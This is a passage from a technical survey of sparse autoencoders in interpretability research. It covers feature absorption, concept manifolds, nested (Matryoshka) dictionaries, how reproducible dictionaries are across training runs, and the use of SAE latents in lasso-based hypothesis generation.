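Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and proved that sparsity causes it. Their proof connects the two dictionaries by a number $\delta$ that runs from 0 (separate) to 1 (merged). The "animal" latent reads the activation along $a - \delta d$ and has the atom $a$. The "dog" latent reads along $d$ and has the atom $d + \delta a$. On a dog, the latents take the values $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

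$$(1-\delta)\,a + (d + \delta a) = a + d$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, and the L1 norm is $2 - \delta$, so more absorption lowers the loss if the data contain any dogs.

The proof leaves out the unit-length constraint, but the result still holds with it. The merged atom has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ before normalization, so the code for a dog has an L1 norm of $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. Separate atoms are therefore not even a local minimum. Delisle and Tan's bound implies that, without a bias, no exact code for a dog can have an L1 norm below 1.41, so full absorption is the exact encoding with the smallest L1 norm.

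A linear change of coordinates cannot remove this incentive to merge the atoms. In any coordinates, the length of $a + d$ is at most the sum of the lengths of $a$ and $d$, and merging uses one latent instead of two. Whitening, for example, can change how much merging reduces the sparsity penalty, but it cannot make the penalty lower for separate atoms than for merged ones.

Hierarchies also violate a condition of Nelson and colleagues' uniqueness theorem. The theorem requires that, for each atom, some two combinations share only that atom, but any two combinations that include $d$ also share $a$. Absorption removes this violation by making "dog" and "other animal" exclusive categories. This agrees with a condition in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that no latent in an optimal dictionary is active only when another one is.

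Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on simulated data with four features. An L1 SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but merged two of them when one occurred only with the other. Even when the more specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, the activation of the general feature's latent dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever both features were present. They also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty and instead limits the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. In a BatchTopK SAE, merging two features frees a latent to represent something else.

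Training may also divide a category arbitrarily among latents. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of one latent that responds only to Border Collies and another that responds to three other dog breeds. It proves that hierarchies create partial minima with such patterns. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss.

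A strong penalty can erase the specific concepts instead of the general one. *HiPACE* (2026) considers inputs on which several children of one parent are active together, such as apple, banana and pear under "fruit". If $k$ children are active and each has its own latent, an L0 penalty charges $k\lambda$. Using only the parent's latent costs $\lambda$ plus a squared error of $k\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the size of what distinguishes each child. The parent alone is cheaper once

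$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three active children and $\alpha = 0.5$, this happens at a penalty weight of 0.375. A setting that the researcher chose for other reasons can therefore affect which level of the hierarchy appears in the dictionary.

### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs using the first letter of a word as the concept, because its correct label is known for every token. They prompted the language model Gemma-2-2B to name a word's first letter and trained linear classifiers (probes) to predict the letter from the activations. They then looked for matching latents in dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 atoms from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma models.

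One latent at layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S". It was a good classifier, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". Instead, a latent that responds to variants of "short" activated. That latent's atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly on this word, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

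Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model used this information. Switching off the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. Switching off the latent had no significant effect after they removed the probe's direction from its atom, so the latent was supplying the first letter.

They measured how often this happens in three steps:

1. Find the latent, or small group of latents, that best classifies words by a given first letter.
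2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. Estimate the effect of switching off each active latent on the model's score for the correct letter, relative to other letters. A word counts as a case of absorption if one latent's effect exceeds every other's by at least 1 and its atom has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

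Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They also found it in L1 SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK SAEs they trained on Llama 3.2 1B. Changing the width or sparsity reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

The measured absorption rates are probably too low, because the method misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still activates weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already copied the letter to the position where it answers. First letters are an unusual concept, though, and the rate could be quite different for other concepts.

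A concept can be present even when its latent is inactive, which is the most serious consequence for safety work. If an SAE had a latent for deception, a more specific latent could absorb the kinds of deception that matter most. A researcher who only looked at the inputs that activate the general latent most strongly would not notice that it was inactive on those kinds.

### Larger dictionaries

Absorption needs no extra atoms, but a larger dictionary makes other mergers possible. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six atoms can describe every coloured shape with two active latents. With nine atoms, it can have a latent for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one needs to be active. The nine-atom encoding is sparser, but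 the six-atom one is closer to how the network represents the shapes. Kolesár and colleagues raised the same problem about merging occupations.

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They compared eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, and two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, but if it got worse, the latent duplicated information already there, and they could swap it for the smaller SAE's version.

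Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted latents by how similar their atoms were to those in the smaller dictionary. For GPT-2, an atom counted as novel if it had no match with a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the SAE with 1,536 atoms, 657 were novel relative to the SAE with 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE reconstructed inputs containing that phrase especially badly. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but many of the other latents in the larger dictionary were finer versions or combinations of latents in the smaller one.

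Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first to test whether atoms break down further. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 atoms and used about four of them to reconstruct each of 49,152 GPT-2 atoms. It decomposed an atom for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, words with a capital E and a few others. Given descriptions of an atom's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct atom from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts resembled the atoms of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 atoms.

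These results show that much of a large dictionary consists of combinations, but they don't show that the parts are the true units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms, and the unexplained variance may include what is specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE also relies on sparsity, so its decomposition depends on its size, as the original SAE's does.

The subdivision also has no obvious end. Bricken and colleagues saw it begin when one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* shows that as a dictionary grows very wide, an optimal L1 solution divides the data until each direction in which an activation lies has its own atom. The paper argues that such splits are not evidence that the network lacks the general concept, because dictionary learning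 would split a hierarchy in any case.

### Concepts that fill a plane or a curve

In the weekday example, the seven days were at right angles to each other, but language models tend to arrange them in a circle. Many other concepts, such as temperature, colour and age, also vary along a curve or surface. Researchers call this curve or surface a concept manifold.

A continuous concept can have infinitely many equally good dictionaries. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle, as they might be for the time of day. Four atoms, pointing in both directions along two perpendicular axes, can represent any point on the circle with at most two latents, and rotating all four together leaves the average L0 and L1 unchanged. If only one latent may be active, eight evenly spaced atoms miss about 5% of the squared length on average and sixteen miss 1.3%, however the set is rotated. If the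 circle instead held only seven points, one for each day of the week, a dictionary with an atom at each point would be better than its rotations in general, because it would represent every day exactly with one latent.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

| Regime | How the atoms represent the manifold |
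|---|---|
| Capture | one small group of atoms spans the manifold, and the same latents are active everywhere on it |
| Shattering | different latents are active on different parts, with almost no overlap |
| Dilution | many latents overlap, and no small group represents the whole manifold |

In simulations with 48 known manifolds, SAEs captured the manifolds best when the number of active latents was close to 4, the number of manifolds present in each input. With more active latents, the SAEs showed dilution.

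They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one by one and measured how well the group reconstructed it. Far more latents improved the reconstruction than the manifold had dimensions, which indicates dilution. On the manifold of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, and others that responded to the decade.

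When Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation along the curve from the centre of "Wednesday" towards the centre of "Thursday", the probabilities of related outputs changed smoothly. Changing a single latent can instead push the activation off the curve, which may explain why steering with individual latents often works poorly. Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that separate training runs disagree partly because a manifold has many equivalent sets of atoms.

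### The arrangement that each SAE suits

The encoder's form also affects which encodings are possible. Suppose the activations for "cold", "mild" and "hot" lie at −1, 0 and 1 along a line. A ReLU latent is active on everything to one side of a threshold, so it can respond to "hot" alone but never to "mild" alone. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) works out such limits for the three common types of SAE. ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. TopK suits concepts that lie in different directions and all need the same number of latents.

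They tested these limits on simulated clusters of points, each standing for one concept. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate. The second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, each with between 6 and 126 dimensions of its own. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so a $k$ that is large enough for one concept can be too small for another with more dimensions.

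Hindupur and colleagues also designed SpaDE, an SAE whose latents respond to activations near a learned point. It had a perfect F1 score on both clusters in the two-dimensional test and the most specific latents on a small language model and the image model DINOv2. But compact clusters suit a method based on distance, and the experiments did not include hierarchies, because all the concepts were mutually exclusive. SpaDE is also more sensitive to coordinates in one respect than SAEs with flat boundaries. Stretching the activations can change which learned point is nearest, while a flat boundary stays flat after any invertible linear map.

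### Nested dictionaries

The most developed remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Its latents have a fixed order. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, for example one with the first 1,000 latents, one with the first 4,000 and one with all of them:

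$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|h - \hat h_{1:m}\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dictionary sizes, and $\hat h_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. The first latents have to reconstruct $h$ reasonably well without the others, which encourages them to represent general concepts.

The dog example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "animal" latent. If this latent is inactive on dogs, the smallest dictionary reconstructs none of $a + d$, so its squared error is 2. If it is active, the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the squared error and reduces the L1 penalty by only $0.59\lambda$, so it now lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.7.

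In a simulation with a tree of features, Bussmann and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE merged parent features with their children, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered directions close to the true ones. They also found that, in a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a version with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active latents per token, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones and slightly worse reconstruction.

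However, nesting replaces one assumption with another, because the researcher chooses the dictionary sizes, which influence how general each level is. The general atoms also depend on the training text. If half of all animals in the text are dogs, the single atom that best reconstructs every animal lies 32 degrees from $a$, toward $d$. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that nesting does not guarantee the same useful features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

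Other methods make the hierarchy more explicit. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns a tree of features, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces the one-step encoder with matching pursuit.

### Interpreting groups of latents

When a concept fills a plane, the plane is not arbitrary even though the individual atoms may be. This suggests interpreting groups of latents together. The idea resembles the repaired group lasso and has a similar drawback, since an analyst who interprets only the group gives up the separate meaning of each latent.

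The groups are hard to find. Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, which assigns each pair of latents a positive number if the two are active together more often than their individual frequencies and the other latents would explain, and a negative number if they tend to exclude each other. Latents that span a plane are active together, while latents for different parts of a curve are not, so both signs help identify groups. On colours, days and temperature, this method separated the groups clearly, but the cosine between atoms did not. Unlike the cosine, the Ising model doesn't depend on the coordinates if the codes stay the same.

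The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias when applied to all the latents of a Llama SAE. It also found a group nobody had looked for, about measurement error and imprecision in science. Bhalla and colleagues still regard the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct.

A researcher who knows how versions of a concept are related can build that knowledge into the SAE. An image model may represent an object differently at each of four orientations, and an ordinary SAE would need a latent for each. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) uses one latent for the object and learns a separate linear map for the rotation. In three image models, such maps explained more than 97% of the variance in the activations of rotated images. Classifiers based on these SAEs were more accurate than those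 based on ordinary SAEs, though reconstruction could be worse.

### Does a useful dictionary have to be unique?

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task. Chanin and colleagues see no harm in some splits, such as separate latents for words starting with an upper-case L and words starting with a lower-case l. On this view, dictionaries are like maps at different scales, and a user can measure how well each one works.

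This is a good answer when success is easy to measure, as in steering a model or classifying text. It doesn't help someone who wants a complete list of a model's concepts, or who treats an inactive latent as evidence that a concept is absent. Those uses require the dictionary to match the model's own features, and some interpretability researchers doubt that any dictionary could.

They argue from a thought experiment in which a model represents a thousand animals in fifty dimensions, each standing for an attribute such as size or furriness. An elephant is then a particular combination of these attributes. Some circuits (parts of the network that carry out one computation) use the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants. Others use the "size" direction, which also applies to houses. The model uses both kinds of direction as features, and a linear readout can recover each of them.

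The animal features and the attribute features cannot all have their true values in one code. The animal features alone add up to the activation, and so do the attribute features, so together they add up to twice the activation. Halving every value corrects the sum, but the code then no longer contains the values that the circuits use.

Sparsity does not settle which encoding is right. Suppose "rabbit" is 0.6 times "size" plus 0.8 times "furriness", where the two attributes are orthogonal unit vectors. If the dictionary has atoms for all three, encoding a rabbit with only the "rabbit" atom gives an L1 norm of 1, while using the two attribute atoms gives 1.4. The SAE therefore sets "furriness" to zero, although a circuit that reads the "furriness" direction receives 0.8. Absorption has the same effect, but here no choice of dictionary would avoid it.

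Critics reply that the attributes are the real units and the animals are only common combinations of them, like "blue square". Defenders respond that a circuit for facts about elephants would then have fifty connections instead of one, making it harder to understand. One compromise is to use whichever description is shorter for each input, so that an unusually cute rabbit is "rabbit" plus a little "cute". Nobody has shown how often language models combine features this way. If they often do, the weights may be a better starting point, because they determine the directions that each circuit reads and writes.

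## How much dictionaries differ between training runs and settings

If many encodings are about equally good, two training runs on the same activations may produce different ones. The simplest test is to change only the random seed, the number that determines an SAE's starting weights. The model, text and settings stay the same, so any difference between the dictionaries comes from training, not from a change of coordinates.

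### Matching atoms across runs

Latents have no natural order, so comparing two dictionaries starts with pairing their atoms. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each atom with the most similar one in the other dictionary, and several atoms may share a counterpart. One-to-one assignment uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose two atoms from run A have cosines of 0.9 and 0.85 with one atom from run B, and 0.2 and 0.3 with another. Nearest-neighbour matching gives both a close match, but one-to-one assignment gives the second a match with a cosine of only 0.3. In practice the two rules give similar results. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of latents counted as matched under each rule overlapped by 98%.

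Researchers often treat two latents as the same if their atoms have a cosine of at least 0.7. Such a match would almost never occur by chance. Among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given atom typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with it.

But the threshold is also lenient, because it counts atoms 45 degrees apart as a match. For example, the dictionary with separate atoms for "animal" and "dog" completely matches the one in which the "dog" atom has absorbed the "animal" direction, because the "animal" atoms are identical and the "dog" atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Yet the "animal" latent is active on dogs only in the first dictionary.

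Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for counting a latent as reproducible. A stricter threshold lowered the share of reproducible latents for every type of SAE they compared, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. The rankings are therefore more informative than any single percentage. The percentages also depend on the coordinates, since stretching the activations changes the cosines.

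### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran the one-to-one assignment twice, once on the atoms and once on the encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with cosines of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on activations from a feedforward sublayer of Pythia-160M over 8 billion tokens, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

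The number of unmatched latents fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and this share appeared to level off above zero. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the latent paired with it in another run had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. A single run therefore misses concepts that another run finds.

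Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Similarities between those dictionaries may partly reflect this common starting point. The same may be true of McCann's closely matching atoms.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. They took one run as the reference and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its latents. A latent is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

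The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable, although a second estimate for the same setting gave 45% and 8%. Across other models, layers and dictionary sizes, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% in Gemma-2-2B to 47% in one of the larger dictionaries for Pythia-160M.

As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share in the GPT-2 setting fell and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept growing, but more and more slowly. Insufficient training therefore explains only part of the instability.

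### What the unstable latents contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents matter by switching them off and comparing the effect with switching off stable ones. Unstable latents are active on fewer tokens (0.18% on average, against 0.44% for stable ones), so the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference. Removing the unstable latents still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

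Unstable latents are typically described as responding to the spelling of words, such as words that start with "Tor", while a typical stable latent responds to "no longer" and similar phrases. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

A latent with a small average effect can still be important. For example, a concept that occurs in one text in a million has almost no effect on average performance, but it may be the one an investigator is looking for.

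### Different atoms in the same subspace

An atom may fail to reappear in a second run because that run ignored that part of the activation space, or because it covered the same part with different atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues argue for the second explanation. The unstable atoms effectively fill about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable atoms. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms account for other runs' unstable atoms almost as well as for its own. A classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms in one run worked about equally well on another.

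The size of the subspace weakens this finding, since a random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain nearly 60% of the squared length of a typical atom. The classifier is better evidence that unstable atoms come from a particular region in every run.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace can cause instability by simulating activations with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the eighty unrelated features almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the twenty features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The theory of unique dictionaries predicts this difficulty, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

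Different choices of atoms within the plane can't fully explain such a low match rate. If each run had spread twenty atoms around the plane, nearly every atom would have had a neighbour within 45 degrees in any other run, which is close enough to count as a match. So some of the learned atoms probably point partly out of the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues report only that the subspaces from different runs are more alike than random ones, and they don't claim that this mechanism explains every unstable latent in a language model.

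The simulation also shows that the missing features can leave traces in the reconstruction errors. For activations with exactly one active unstable latent, Gerasimov and colleagues added the error back to that latent's atom and clustered the resulting vectors. The cluster centres were closer to the true features than the learned atoms were. But the method requires knowing how many features to look for, and building the corrected atoms into the SAE did not improve its reconstruction.

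### A more favourable estimate

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) disputes the view that SAE dictionaries are inherently irreproducible. It reports agreement of 0.82 between TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M and 0.79 for Gemma-2-2B. These figures are average cosines between atoms matched one-to-one, not the proportion of atoms that are shared. An average of 0.8 could mean that every atom has a cosine of 0.8 with its partner, or that 80% of the atoms are identical and the rest are unrelated.

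The three main studies therefore measure different things:

| Study | Matching | What it reports | Result for TopK SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | one-to-one, on atoms and encoder weights | share of latents with cosines of at least 0.7 | 42% in Pythia-160M, 30% in Llama 3 8B |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | nearest atom | how often each latent finds a cosine of at least 0.7 | 52% stable and 10% unstable in GPT-2 |
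| Song and colleagues | one-to-one, on atoms | average cosine | 0.82 in Pythia-160M, 0.79 in Gemma-2-2B |

Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest agreement for each type of SAE, so their figures are best cases rather than typical results. For Pythia, the best TopK setting had 20 active latents, the lowest number they tried. The dictionary had 16,384 latents, half as many as Paulo and Belrose's SAEs for the same model. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow and as more latents are active.

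An average cosine also has to be compared with the value expected by chance. Two random dictionaries of this size in 768 dimensions would score below 0.2, so 0.82 is far above chance. In the simulation by Song and colleagues described earlier, with 16 atoms in eight dimensions, two random dictionaries would score about 0.6, so the L1 SAE's 0.63 was hardly better than chance.

Agreement was lowest for rare latents. The average cosine similarity was 0.51 for those active on at most about two tokens per million and 0.96 for the most frequent. Song and colleagues also had a language model describe the latents in each pair and rate how similar the descriptions were. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58, about 83% of the total, averaged 8.3 out of 10, while those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

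In simulations, runs can disagree even when each recovers the true features well. With 80 true features and 160 latents, the best matches to the true features had an average cosine of 0.95, but the score between two runs was only 0.77. The SAEs had learned several near-copies of each feature, and the copies differed from run to run. With 800 true features and only 80 latents, both scores were lower (0.75 and 0.60) because each run had to leave most features out.

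### The L1 penalty is not the main cause

Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs with an L1 penalty vary the least between runs. We would expect them to vary the most if this penalty, which lasso also uses, made their dictionaries arbitrary. All the SAEs in this table have 16,384 latents and use layer 7 of GPT-2. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active latents.

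| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
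| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Paulo and Belrose likewise found more overlap between L1 SAEs than between TopK SAEs on GPT-2. However, the L1 SAE with 91 active latents reconstructs slightly worse than the TopK SAE with 32. Greater stability doesn't always mean worse reconstruction, since a JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents explains as much variance as a TopK SAE with 80 and has a third as many unstable latents.

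A likely reason for the stability of L1 SAEs is that the L1 norm breaks ties. TopK treats exact codes that use the same number of latents as equally good, whereas the L1 penalty is usually lower for one of them, as in the weekday example. Which code has the lowest penalty depends on the coordinates, but it is the same for every run in those coordinates. L1 SAEs would then resemble lasso, which is stable but not invariant.

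Song and colleagues, however, found that L1 SAEs were the least consistent of the seven types they tested. The table shows the average cosine for six of them. A gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, with an L1 penalty on the first computation.

| SAE | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
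| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

They link the low score partly to latents that are rarely or never active. Such latents learn little and stay near their random starting directions, so they have no counterpart in another run. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that revives inactive latents and trained on twice as many tokens. Only 0.3% of the latents in their L1 SAEs were unstable, so few can have been dead. Training L1 SAEs with and without the extra term, and scoring both with the same measure, would show whether inactive latents explain the conflict. The large difference between the two JumpReLU scores also suggests that the ranking depends on the model and on details of training.

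The two groups disagree about how stable L1 SAEs are. Whichever group is right, seed dependence does not require an L1 penalty, because TopK SAEs have no such penalty and still vary between runs in all three studies.

### The wrong number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct number of active latents, and that an SAE with too few learns the wrong atoms. Researchers usually treat the choice of this number as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.

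One simulation used five features at right angles, with two active on average. The first feature tended to occur together with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of 2 active latents recovered all five. Another SAE started from the correct solution but was allowed an average of only 1.8 active latents. Training moved it away from that solution, and the atoms for the other four features each gained a positive component along the first feature. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, this component was negative.

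The single "animal" atom in the Matryoshka example tilted towards dogs for the same reason. An SAE that can't use a separate latent for a feature can still reconstruct part of it by adding it to the atoms of features that occur alongside it. In a larger simulation with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE with only 5 active latents had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that with too few active latents, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error.

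Too many active latents also produced mixed atoms but left many others correct, whereas too few affected every atom. An SAE that started training with 20 active latents and ended with 11 found the right features, but one that went from 2 to 11 did not fully recover.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the right number of active latents without knowing the true features by using the average absolute cosine between all pairs of atoms in the dictionary. Mixing features makes atoms more alike, and in the simulations this average was lowest at the correct number. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and classifiers that used a few latents also performed best near 200. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso caution that the average can be flat over a wide range, so it is better at ruling out values that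 are too low than at finding the best one.

Choosing the number of active latents to maximize agreement between runs might give a number that is far too low. In GPT-2, raising the number from 32 to 80 more than doubled the share of unstable latents, and Song and colleagues' best setting for Pythia was 20. With too few active latents, a dictionary could learn mixtures of features that are still reproducible, because they follow from correlations in the data, which are the same in every run. Song and colleagues warn that high agreement combined with poor reconstruction may be a sign of too few active latents.

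### Making dictionaries more reproducible

Some remedies restrict the solutions that training can reach. The ordered SAE of Wang and colleagues extends the Matryoshka idea by ending a nested dictionary at every latent, which gives the latents a strict order. In their simulation, it raised the agreement between runs from 0.57 to 0.66. On Gemma-2-2B, only the earliest latents became more consistent. The advantage over one of the Matryoshka SAEs disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 of the 4,096 latents, and over the whole dictionary the ordered SAE was less consistent than the Matryoshka versions. Matryoshka SAEs agreed less than ordinary TopK SAEs in both this simulation and Song and colleagues' experiments, so reducing absorption doesn't necessarily make runs agree.

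Archetypal SAEs tie each atom to representative points in the training data, which gives different runs a common reference. Their inventors tested them on image models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried them on GPT-2 activations but could not get competitive reconstruction.

They also tried moving gradually from the ordinary squared error to the error that whitening implies. This made the latents more stable but substantially lowered the explained variance, partly because that metric is based on the ordinary squared error.

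Pooling several runs worked best in these experiments. The method combined the atoms of independently trained SAEs, dropped near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as the original. Its accuracy with single-latent classifiers rose slightly, from 0.656 to 0.673, but its score for targeting one class fell from 0.107 to 0.090. A modest number of runs was enough to fill most of the dictionary with stable latents.

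However, pooling multiplies the compute needed for training, and selecting the most frequent atoms leaves out concepts that appear in only some runs. The further training also made some of the selected latents less stable again, which suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction. Like any method that selects for agreement, pooling can't remove errors that all the runs share.

### SAE latents as regressors in lasso

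In some applications, lasso's dependence on the encoding applies directly to SAEs, because lasso uses the SAE's latents as regressors. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use SAEs to find what distinguishes, for example, popular headlines from unpopular ones. They train a TopK SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts, and then use lasso to select the latents that predict the outcome. A language model describes each selected latent in words, and the description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines get more clicks if they mention surprise.

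Absorption can change the result in the same way as a new baseline category. Suppose an outcome is 5 for texts about dogs, 5 for texts about other animals and 1 for texts about neither, with one text of each kind. With separate latents, "animal" is active on the first two texts and "dog" on the first. With absorption, one latent is active only on dogs and the other only on other animals. If every active latent has the value 1, the second encoding is an invertible linear rewriting of the first, since "other animal" is "animal" minus "dog". With the same loss and penalty weight as in the earlier three-group example, lasso gives:

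| Dictionary | Latents selected | Fitted values | Estimated effect of mentioning an animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | "animal" | 4.5, 4.5, 2 | 2.5 |
| With absorption | "dog" and "other animal" | 4, 4, 3 | 1 |

OLS gives an effect of 4 with either dictionary. Lasso gives different estimates and different hypotheses for the two dictionaries. Only the first dictionary yields the simple statement that animals raise the outcome. In two real training runs, the encoders are nonlinear, so one run's latents are generally not a linear transformation of the other's, and even OLS could give different predictions.

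The consequences are milder here than in the economic studies, because lasso only selects candidate hypotheses, and the researcher can test each one separately and reject the bad ones. Of the 60 hypotheses that Movva and colleagues generated for three real datasets, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for other methods. However, testing can't recover a good hypothesis that lasso never selected.

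Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, show how much the selection of latents can depend on how they are prepared. They built two collections of US Congress bill summaries with known differences in topic, and scored from 0 to 1 how well each method recovered three of those differences. When the relevant topics were rare in one of the collections, ordinary lasso scored 0.39. Subtracting each topic group's average from the latents and the outcome raised the score to 0.52, and also giving rare groups more weight raised it to 0.73. These steps change what the regression estimates, so the gains are not purely an effect of encoding.

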